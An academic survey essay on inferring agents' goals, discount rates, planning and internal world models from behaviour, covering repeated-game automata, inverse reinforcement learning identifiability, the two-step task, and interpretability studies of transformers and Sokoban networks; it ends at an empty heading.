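In standard game theory, two players who know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play should defect throughout. Defecting is better in the last round whatever the other player does, so nothing in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that this result contrasts strikingly with experiments, where people often cooperate. He had shown in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that a limit on memory can explain cooperation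 between players who care only about their own payoffs.

The simplest case is two players who each have at least two states but fewer than T. If both use tit-for-tat, neither can gain by switching alone to another machine, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A player who defects before round T gains 1 but loses at least 2 when tit-for-tat retaliates. Defecting only in round T would avoid retaliation, but a machine with fewer than T states can't do this. It receives the same signal in every round as long as its opponent cooperates, so by round T it must have returned to a state in which it cooperates.

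Neyman's theorem also covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if a game of T rounds is long enough and each player has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium has an average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 3 and a million rounds, the range is 100 to 10^18 states, assuming that a million rounds is long enough. Tit-for-tat alone no longer works when players have T or more states, since either could defect in the last round, so in this equilibrium they choose their machines at random. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games. When the number of states grows exponentially with T, the limit on states no longer changes the equilibria, and players again defect in every round.

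Cooperation in a game known to end after round T is weak evidence about a player's memory, because players with only two states can cooperate in equilibrium, and so can players with far more than T. A player that cooperates until round T and then defects gives much better evidence. If its opponent always cooperated and it had no clock, it must have at least T states.

Rubinstein studied an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. Two tit-for-tat players would always cooperate, so they would never use the state in which they defect. Each could drop that state without changing its payoff, but it could then no longer punish defection, so the other player would gain by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore not a solution, and the players instead either always defect or take turns exploiting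 each other.

Rubinstein's players can also use each other's actions to keep count. Suppose one player repeats an action for two rounds and uses an extra state to keep count. If the other player changes its action between those rounds, the first can drop the extra state and respond to the change instead. In a solution, both players therefore change their actions at the same time.

Because the players keep no unnecessary states, their behaviour reveals more about their structure than behaviour usually can. If two such players settle into a pattern that repeats every three rounds, each has exactly three states. If players could keep unnecessary states, the same pattern would put no upper limit on how many each has.

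It can also be hard to separate what an agent wants from how long it expects an interaction to last. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* considers the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often reject small offers, perhaps because they dislike unfairness, or because they expect to play again and want a reputation for refusing bad deals.

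In Clifton's model, the responder regards any offer below 40% as unfair and rejects it if it is less than F + I, where F is the responder's dislike of unfairness and I is the expected benefit in later rounds, both measured as shares of the money. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 rejects every offer below 20%, and so does one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. No number of games played under these expectations can tell them apart. But if both know that there will be no later round, I is zero for both, so the first rejects an offer of 10% and the second accepts it.

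## Inferring goals and discounting from choices

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may care about fairness or about later rounds. The same ambiguity arises for any agent whose actions have later consequences, because each choice reflects both what the agent gains immediately and what it expects to gain afterwards.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals from its policy. It represents the goals as a reward function, which gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The observer already knows the environment, which Richens and colleagues instead recovered from an agent's policy and goals. Most of the results below also assume that the observer knows the policy exactly.

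If the agent always takes the best action, its policy reveals very little about its goals. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so is consistent with any behaviour. An agent that chooses at random but favours better actions is more informative, because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

### Many goals for one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent of this kind in a problem that never ends. The agent receives a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number λ, on top of its reward. The best policy then takes action a in state s with probability

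π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The probabilities for each state must add up to 1, so V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Taking logarithms in the first equation and substituting for Q gives

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

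Suppose the observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can replace V. The resulting reward gives Q(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s), so λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) equals v(s). The function v therefore satisfies the equation for the agent's value. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function for this reward and π is the best policy.

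With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so one number in the reward function remains free for each state.

For example, an agent can stay in room A or B or move to the other room, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Two very different reward functions lead to the same policy:

| Reward function | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
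|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolls | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |

Under the tolls, being in A is worth 10 more than being in B. Leaving A earns 9 more immediately than staying, but loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 in later value. Leaving B loses 9 immediately and gains 9 later. Both agents therefore choose between staying and leaving with equal probability at every step, forever, even though one agent's immediate rewards depend strongly on its choices.

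The two agents behave differently under a second discount rate. If γ is 0.5, being in A is still worth 10 more than being in B to the agent with tolls, but discounting now reduces this difference to 5 when it chooses. Leaving A is better than staying by 4, and staying in B is better than leaving by 4, so this agent makes each of these choices 98% of the time. The indifferent agent still chooses each option half the time.

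Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward function determine that function up to an added constant if their discount rates or environments differ enough. Within one setting, adding w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) w(s′) to the reward leaves the policy unchanged for any function w. The two settings differ enough if only constant changes to the reward leave both policies unchanged. In the two rooms, keeping γ at 0.9 and swapping the effects of the two actions, but not their rewards, would also be enough.

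The observer needs a reason to believe that the reward is the same in both settings, because two people who differ in patience may also want different things. If the settings are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Runs with a known end

Watching a run that ends at a known step can give an observer the same kind of information as watching the agent in a second environment. On the last step, the agent with tolls has no later value to consider, so it leaves A or stays in B 99.99% of the time. One step earlier, being in A is worth 10 more than being in B, so the agent stays or leaves with equal probability, as it does at every step before that. An observer who stops watching one step early sees only these 50/50 choices.

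The last two steps determine the whole reward function up to a constant. The last step shows that leaving A gives 9 more reward than staying, and that staying in B gives 9 more than leaving. The coin toss one step earlier shows that the discounted advantage of being in A is 9, which fixes the rewards in one room relative to those in the other.

This reasoning works only if the rewards are the same at every step and the observer knows the value of each final state, which is zero here. Cao and colleagues show that if the rewards can vary over time, the observer can again choose the values freely at every step before the end.

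*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives general conditions for identifying the reward in environments without randomness. In these environments, the probability of a whole run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one run is twice as likely as another from the same start, its total reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy therefore always determines the differences in total reward between such runs.

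The observer can divide these totals into rewards for single actions only if the runs combine the actions in enough different ways. Kim and colleagues prove that the division is possible if the agent could be at any state-action pair after exactly T₀ steps and the run lasts at least 2T₀ steps. When every pair is reachable from every other, such a T₀ exists if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor greater than 1.

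Suppose the agent has to move between rooms A and B at every step but can choose between two doors. Every loop then has an even length. If we add 5 to all the rewards in A and subtract 5 from all those in B, the undiscounted totals of all runs from the same start change by the same amount. The agent's choice of doors therefore can't reveal whether it prefers A to B, however long the runs are. If the agent can also stay where it is, there is a loop of length one, and its choices can reveal this preference. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value in a maze to let the mice stand still.

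Randomness in the environment can hide a goal completely. If every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does, a preference for one state never affects its choices. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments that meet similar conditions on loops and in which the agent has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. They also note that the observer needs many runs, because each run has only one last step.

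### Preferences that reverse

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent's preferences between the same future rewards never reverse as time passes.

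*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. Going home is worth 0 and ends the run. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. But after the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

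Three kinds of agent handle this reversal differently. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent replans at each step and assumes it will follow the new plan, so it buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive agent's goals. Under that assumption, buying a membership and going home makes sense only if the agent values the purchase itself. The observer would conclude that the agent likes owning a membership, when it dislikes paying for one.

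Even an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts can't recover its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy naive and sophisticated agents leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, as in the exponential case. The inferred reward can also mislead an observer who uses it to work out what an agent with consistent preferences should do. In nearly every environment they consider, some reward function fits the observed behaviour but gives the wrong answer, unless the observed agent and the consistent one discount a reward by the same factor over the first step. The result also covers agents that count rewards only up to a fixed planning horizon.

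These environments are consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues because they don't meet the covering condition, which requires that states can recur within a run. Here, every run ends within a fixed number of steps under any policy, so no state can recur. If an agent could return to a state, it might keep doing so past any fixed limit.

### Measuring patience in two periods

So far the observer has known how the agent discounts. When the observer doesn't know, seeing the end of the run can help reveal it.

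Suppose an agent makes one choice in each of two periods. The first choice leads to either state X or state Y, and the second is between options a and b. In X, a is worth 1 more than b, and in Y the two are worth the same. We set the value of b to zero in both states. Before each choice, every option also receives a random bonus that only the agent sees. The bonuses follow the distribution assumed by the logit model, so the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values.

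In the last period, the agent chooses a 73% of the time in X and 50% of the time in Y, from which the observer can infer the differences of 1 and 0. The expected value of the agent's choice, including the bonus, is

ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313 in X and ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.693 in Y.

Reaching X instead of Y therefore adds 0.620. If the two options in the first period have equal immediate payoffs, the log-odds of choosing the one that leads to X are 0.620γ. An agent that chooses it 62% of the time has log-odds of 0.5, so its discount factor γ is 0.5/0.620, or about 0.81.

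If the observer leaves before the last period, they can identify only the product of the discount factor γ and the later value. The product is 0.5 if γ is 0.81 and X is worth 0.62 more, if γ is 0.5 and X is worth 1 more, or if γ is 0.25 and X is worth 2 more. So an impatient agent with a lot at stake later makes the same choices as a patient one with less at stake.

Seeing the last period wouldn't be enough to infer γ without the assumption that immediate payoffs are equal. If they can differ, γ could be 1 if the option leading to X is worth 0.12 less immediately, or 0 if that option is worth 0.5 more. The inferred γ also depends on the value of b. The last choice compares a with b, not X with Y, so it wouldn't change if both a and b were worth 0.38 more in X. Reaching X would then add 1 instead of 0.620, and γ would be 0.5.

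### What economists assume

Economists call models like this dynamic discrete choice models and use them to study decisions such as when to replace a bus engine or leave a job. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that, without further restrictions, any discount factor of at least 0 and below 1 can fit the data with suitable payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2018) report in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

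The alternative is to find something that changes the agent's future without changing its immediate payoffs. Abbring and Daljord give the example of a drug insurance plan in which patients pay 25% of the cost until their spending for the year reaches $2,510, and then the full cost until it reaches $5,726. A patient who ignores the future will cut back only after spending passes $2,510, whereas one who looks ahead may cut back as it gets close, even though each purchase still costs the same.

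Abbring and Daljord show that in an endless problem, one comparison like this may leave several possible discount factors, although researchers had often assumed it determines just one. In their example with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. The difference in later value also depends on γ, so a low γ with a large difference can produce the same response as a high γ with a small one. In the two-period example, nothing follows the last period, so the 0.620 doesn't depend on γ and there is only one solution.

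Magnac and Thesmar found a condition that gives a single discount factor. It requires two states in which choosing option k now instead of a reference option makes the same difference in value, assuming the agent takes the reference option next and chooses optimally after that. Abbring and Daljord object that this difference already includes later payoffs, and that few real situations would keep it fixed while changing the rest of the future.

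Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that restrictions from economic theory, such as requiring payoffs to always rise with some quantity, can identify the discount factor without fixing any option's payoff. Inferring the discount factor also depends on what is assumed about the distribution of the random bonuses. In the two-period example, a choice probability of 73% corresponds to a difference of 1 only under the logit model, and Abbring and Daljord note that if the distribution could be almost anything, nothing could be learned about the discount factor from choices. Bunting (2024), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, lists a known discount factor, a payoff of zero for one option and a known distribution of bonuses among the standard assumptions, and warns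 that they are "not innocuous".

### Data that stop too early

Many panels, which are records of the same people over several periods, cover a few years of a much longer working life. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) ask what is identifiable when a panel ends before the decision-maker's horizon.

If the panel covers the whole horizon, and the discount factor and the distribution of bonuses are known, the choices determine all the payoffs relative to one reference option. When payoffs can vary freely from period to period, the discount factor is "purely cosmetic", because changes in the payoffs can offset any change in it.

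If the panel stops early, the observer doesn't know the value of each state that the agent could reach just after the data end. Only differences between these values affect choices, so the number of unknowns is at most the number of such states minus one. In the two-period example without its last period, those states are X and Y, which leaves one unknown even if the observer knows γ. Setting all the final values to zero would treat the last year of data as the last year of the agent's life. Arcidiacono and Miller regard this as a crippling limitation because the inferred payoffs would then change with the length of the panel.

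A better remedy is available when some action wipes out the effects of earlier choices, as replacing a bus engine does. Suppose the agent in the example lives for another forty years after the second period, but option b leads to the same state from both X and Y and pays the same in each. The value of a state equals the value of taking b there minus the logarithm of the probability of choosing b. The value of b is the same in X and Y, so the forty years cancel out, and the difference between the two states is

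ln(0.5) − ln(0.269) = 0.620,

where 0.5 and 0.269 are the probabilities of choosing b in Y and X. With equal immediate payoffs in the first period, the observer again gets a discount factor of 0.81 without seeing the end. What matters is therefore whether the unseen part of the future cancels out, which may not require watching the agent until it stops.

The method assumes that b has the same payoff in both states, which the data can't confirm. A new engine may well be worth the same whatever the condition of the old one, but the cost of changing jobs could easily depend on the job a person is leaving.

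### An unknown planner

All these methods assume a rule that turns goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and the planner p maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

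Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Three pairs are especially simple:

- The planner ignores its reward, which is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the signs of the rewards in the second pair are reversed.

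Any planner p and reward function R produce the same policy as the pair −p and −R, where −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. A robot that always follows the arrow to the reward may want the reward and choose well, or it may want to avoid the reward and choose as badly as possible. Testing it in more environments wouldn't show which is true, because both pairs produce the same choices in every environment.

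An assistant that inferred the reversed reward would work against the person it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no policy is safe for the assistant if any reward function is possible. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its loss relative to the best policy is at least half the largest such loss possible under any policy and reward function.

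Preferring the simplest explanation does little to single out the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three simple pairs need only a few instructions beyond those for π, so they are close to the minimum. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the intended one, so the two are almost equally simple.

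As with Altair's limit on description length, the result depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. This is a gap in the argument, but it would be strange to choose a language in which a minus sign is hard to write.

We have some reason to expect the shortest program for an agent's behaviour to contain a goal and a planner. If the agent pursues one goal in a thousand environments, a program that stores the goal once and plans for each environment should be shorter than a list of a thousand policies. But we could still call that whole program the planner and say that it ignores its reward. So we might find the right mechanism by looking for the shortest program and still not know which part of it to call the goal.

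Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which concern the agent's reward or planner and can't be derived from its behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Most people would probably say that a person who buys a gym membership and never goes wanted to get fit, although the behaviour fits equally well with wanting only to own the membership.

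The observer can rule out a lot by assuming only that the agent does better by its own goals than it would by acting at random. The reversed pair violates this assumption whenever the intended pair satisfies it. A planner that ignores a reward of zero also violates it, because no policy can do better than any other. But the second of the three simple pairs easily satisfies it, since that pair describes an agent that wants only to take the actions it takes. To exclude that pair, the observer has to assume something about what agents can want, such as that their rewards depend on the states they reach and not directly on their actions.

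## Experiments that look for planning and maps behind actions

Inferring goals from choices requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to test one such assumption directly, that the agent plans. A planning agent, which they call model-based, predicts where each action will lead and compares the results. A model-free agent stores how well each action has turned out and repeats the ones that turned out best.

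A planner and an agent with stored responses behave alike in a familiar setting. If the bridge is the quickest way to work, the planner chooses it, and the other agent has learned to choose it too. They behave differently when a reward or a route changes and neither has yet experienced the consequences. If the radio reports that the bridge has closed, the planner takes the tunnel that morning, while the other agent keeps driving to the bridge until enough wasted trips have lowered the bridge's stored value.

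Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe outcome devaluation, the traditional test for planning in animals. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness. The animal then gets the levers back, but they no longer deliver pellets, so it can't learn from new outcomes. A planner avoids the lever that used to produce the flavour paired with illness, while an agent that relies on stored values presses both as before. Animals usually behave like planners early in training, but after long practice under some conditions they keep pressing both levers. An observer who saw only ordinary lever-pressing would see no sign of this shift.

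### The two-step task

Each devaluation gives the experimenter only one chance to see the difference. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that repeats the test throughout a session (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*). On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B, which lead to one of two states, say red or blue. A leads to red 70% of the time and to blue otherwise, and B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the person must keep learning, but the 70/30 split never changes.

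Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two kinds of agent. Suppose an agent chooses A, which leads to blue with probability 0.3, then lands in blue and wins. If it relies on stored values, it raises the value of A and becomes more likely to choose A again. If it plans, it raises the value of blue and becomes more likely to switch to B, which leads to blue with probability 0.7. For example, if the win raises the value of blue by 0.2, the planner's value for A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and its value for B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

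| Last trial | Stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat more | Repeat more |
| Common transition, no win | Repeat less | Repeat less |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat more | Repeat less |
| Rare transition, no win | Repeat less | Repeat more |

Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed the first effect, 10 showed the second and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model that runs both procedures and averages their values. The median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning.

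Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. They found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to the difference between expected and actual reward, reflected a mixture of stored values and values computed by planning. The standard theory had linked this signal to stored values alone. The planning values contributed more to the signal in people whose choices looked more like planning. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate system for stored values.

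The weights of 61% and 39% assume that each person's procedure lies between the two candidates. Someone using a third procedure would still receive a pair of weights.

### Stored responses that look like plans

Akam and colleagues built such procedures and simulated them. They started from a practical problem with the original task, where planning brings almost no extra reward. With the best settings, their planner won on 55.7% of trials and their agent with stored values on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only at the second choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brings no advantage in this task. People who have been told the rules may plan anyway, but an animal has little reason to.

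Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version of the task in which planning helps more. The common transition happens 80% of the time, and each state has a single option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the agent with stored values on 59.4%.

But in this version the agent with stored values also produced the planner's pattern, even though it ignored transitions. A planner tends to repeat its choice after a common transition with a win or a rare transition without one. The chance of getting one of these two results is 80% after choosing the better option and only 20% after choosing the worse one. The agent with stored values chooses the better option mostly when those values already favour it strongly, and it then tends to repeat that choice whatever happens,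 so its repeats often follow the same results as a planner's. Adding a term for repeating correct choices to the statistical analysis removed the false sign of planning.

That correction didn't help with another agent, which follows four fixed rules. After a win in red or a loss in blue it chooses A, and after a win in blue or a loss in red it chooses B. This agent only needs to remember how the last trial ended, and it never predicts anything. Between swaps, its rules pick the better option 80% of the time, so it wins about 60% of all trials. Its choices show the planner's pattern strongly, even in the corrected analysis. An observer can still distinguish it from a planner by checking the effect of trials before the last one, which fades gradually for a planner but is absent for this agent.

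A more elaborate agent also passes that check. It continually updates an estimate of which state is currently more likely to give a reward, then uses a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice. If it starts out considering both states equally likely to be the better one, a win in red makes it 80% sure that red is better, and another on the next trial makes it about 94% sure. It won about as often as the planner, and the effect of past trials on its choices faded in the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart only by fitting both procedures to the data and comparing the fits. They had 100,000 simulated trials from each agent. They warn that the comparison will be harder in real experiments, which are much shorter and whose subjects may not follow any of the candidate procedures exactly.

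Animals might use something like this, since Nicoletti and Celani needed very few internal states to reproduce the choices of mice in changing environments.

### Instructions, practice and changing routes

Akam and colleagues doubt that their stored-response agents explain the original results in people. The participants had learned the task's structure beforehand, which probably encouraged them to plan, and 200 trials gave them little chance to discover a regularity that appears only over many changes in the payoffs. After much more practice, people can do a second demanding task at the same time without disrupting their apparently planned choices. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced the planning with a fixed rule. The same pattern of choices is therefore better evidence of planning in an instructed beginner than in an animal after months of training.

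Experimenters can also change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. The rule "after a win in red, choose A" then fails, but a planner that keeps learning the transitions can adapt.

Even the reversal doesn't rule out every explanation based on stored responses. With two possible payoffs and two possible sets of transitions, there are four situations, and an agent could estimate which one it is in and look up the right choice. But the reversal makes the stored-response explanation more complicated, which is a reason to think it less likely, especially if the subject has had little time to learn the responses.

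### Testing a sequence model for a map

Planning requires some model of where actions lead, so researchers have also tested trained networks for such models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east", and the network learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

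The usual test of such a network is whether its next prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show how weak this test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up in one but not the other.

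They therefore compared longer continuations, using the idea of equivalent histories behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination allow the same continuations. For the compression test, they took two such routes and sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after the first. The network failed if any turn in any of these had a probability of 1% or less after the second. For the distinction test, they took two routes that led to different situations and checked whether the network correctly identified the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the continuations it identified that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it identified.

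| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | about 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

When the continuations were one turn long, the network trained on random walks scored 100% for compression, so its 50% score is due entirely to mismatches that appear after the first turn. The test is also strict, since about half of all comparisons would fail if each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of exposing a mismatch.

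Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. The random-walk network's map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across the city. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

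The network trained on varied shortest paths produced valid routes 96% of the time without detours. This fell to 64% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the least likely legal alternative, and to 4% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network was much more robust, producing valid routes 74% of the time even when random legal turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games scored 0% for compression and one trained on randomly generated games scored 98%, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Expert games and shortest paths cover a narrow range of situations, so a network can predict them well without learning which moves or turns are possible in other situations.

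### How a trained network extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a network a new task instead of extending the sequence. They trained it further on a small set of examples from that task and examined its answers to the rest. If the network had learned the underlying states of its world, it should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state and usually be able to give different answers for different states.

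One network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. Newton's law gives the force on a planet from its distance to the sun and the two masses. When the researchers trained the network to predict this force, its answers didn't follow the law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Networks trained on Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the reconstructed board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Their original training had rewarded only legal next moves, and they seemed to group positions by which moves were legal.

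Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure with planets to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't recover a law that depends on accurate distances. Liu and colleagues report that a transformer trained with continuous coordinates and some noise learned to fit ellipses to the orbits.

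They report that the network represented forces instead when they also limited it to the most recent positions. Predicting the next position with Newton's equations requires only the last two, provided the interval between them is short, whereas fitting an ellipse requires a longer record. Networks of the same general type can therefore predict orbits in two different ways, and limiting how much of the past they receive as input influences which one they learn.

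### Looking inside the taxi network

Other researchers have rerun the taxi tests with different training or different questions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models (2025)* changed the pairs of starting points and destinations so that they required no longer-range planning than the training routes, because a network with a good map might otherwise fail by planning badly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement (2026)* found that training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced the precision of its distinctions.

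In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the original network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they found a direction in this activity, meaning a particular pattern across the network's numbers. From these directions, they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then finished the route from there in at least one test.

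The researchers looked for streets in the network by inserting the pattern for one intersection, giving the network a turn direction and checking which intersection's pattern grew most. That pattern matched the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also had what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had much more difficulty reaching distant destinations.

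Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has a highly accurate map but sometimes fails to track its current position on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which were very rare in the training data, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger than it. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

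The compression test was detecting errors later in the journey. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 98.3% to 16.7%, but the network still had the correct intersection 99.8% of the time.

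Vafa and colleagues were right that the network breaks the rules of the map on long routes, but their inference that it never recovered the map looks much weaker. "Highly faithful" may still be an overstatement, since nearly a quarter of streets failed the strictest test. The random-walk network was also the best of the three on the original tests, so these results don't show that the two networks trained on shortest paths have a good map.

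### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the network a world model or a search procedure, though it could still have developed either during training.

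Earlier researchers suspected planning because this type of network solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues point out that learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions.

The researchers first tried to decode two facts about each square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Their decoders were simple weighted sums of the network's internal values at that square, and they did far better than the same kind of decoder applied to the board itself. The network had therefore already computed much of what was needed to predict the moves.

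Across the whole board, the decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short path that a wall or another box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

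The decoded path might still have had no effect on what the player did. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution, 200 with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box. They added the decoder's signal for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its signal for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the player solved the puzzle by the long route, which it wouldn't normally take. For comparison, they also tried random signals of about the same size.

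| Network layer | Player's route | Random signal | Box's route | Random signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plans changed along with the moves, which is strong evidence that the plans guide the actions, though the random signals also succeeded surprisingly often. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, because it comes mainly from selected examples of plans being revised and from the general improvement with extra time.

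In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) work out part of the calculation in a Sokoban network of this kind. Certain connections encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along the path and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge. These connections are part of a learned transition model that the network uses to build plans. The theorem about goals of bounded depth could show only that an agent's choices contain such information, not that the agent uses it.

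### What each kind of evidence can settle

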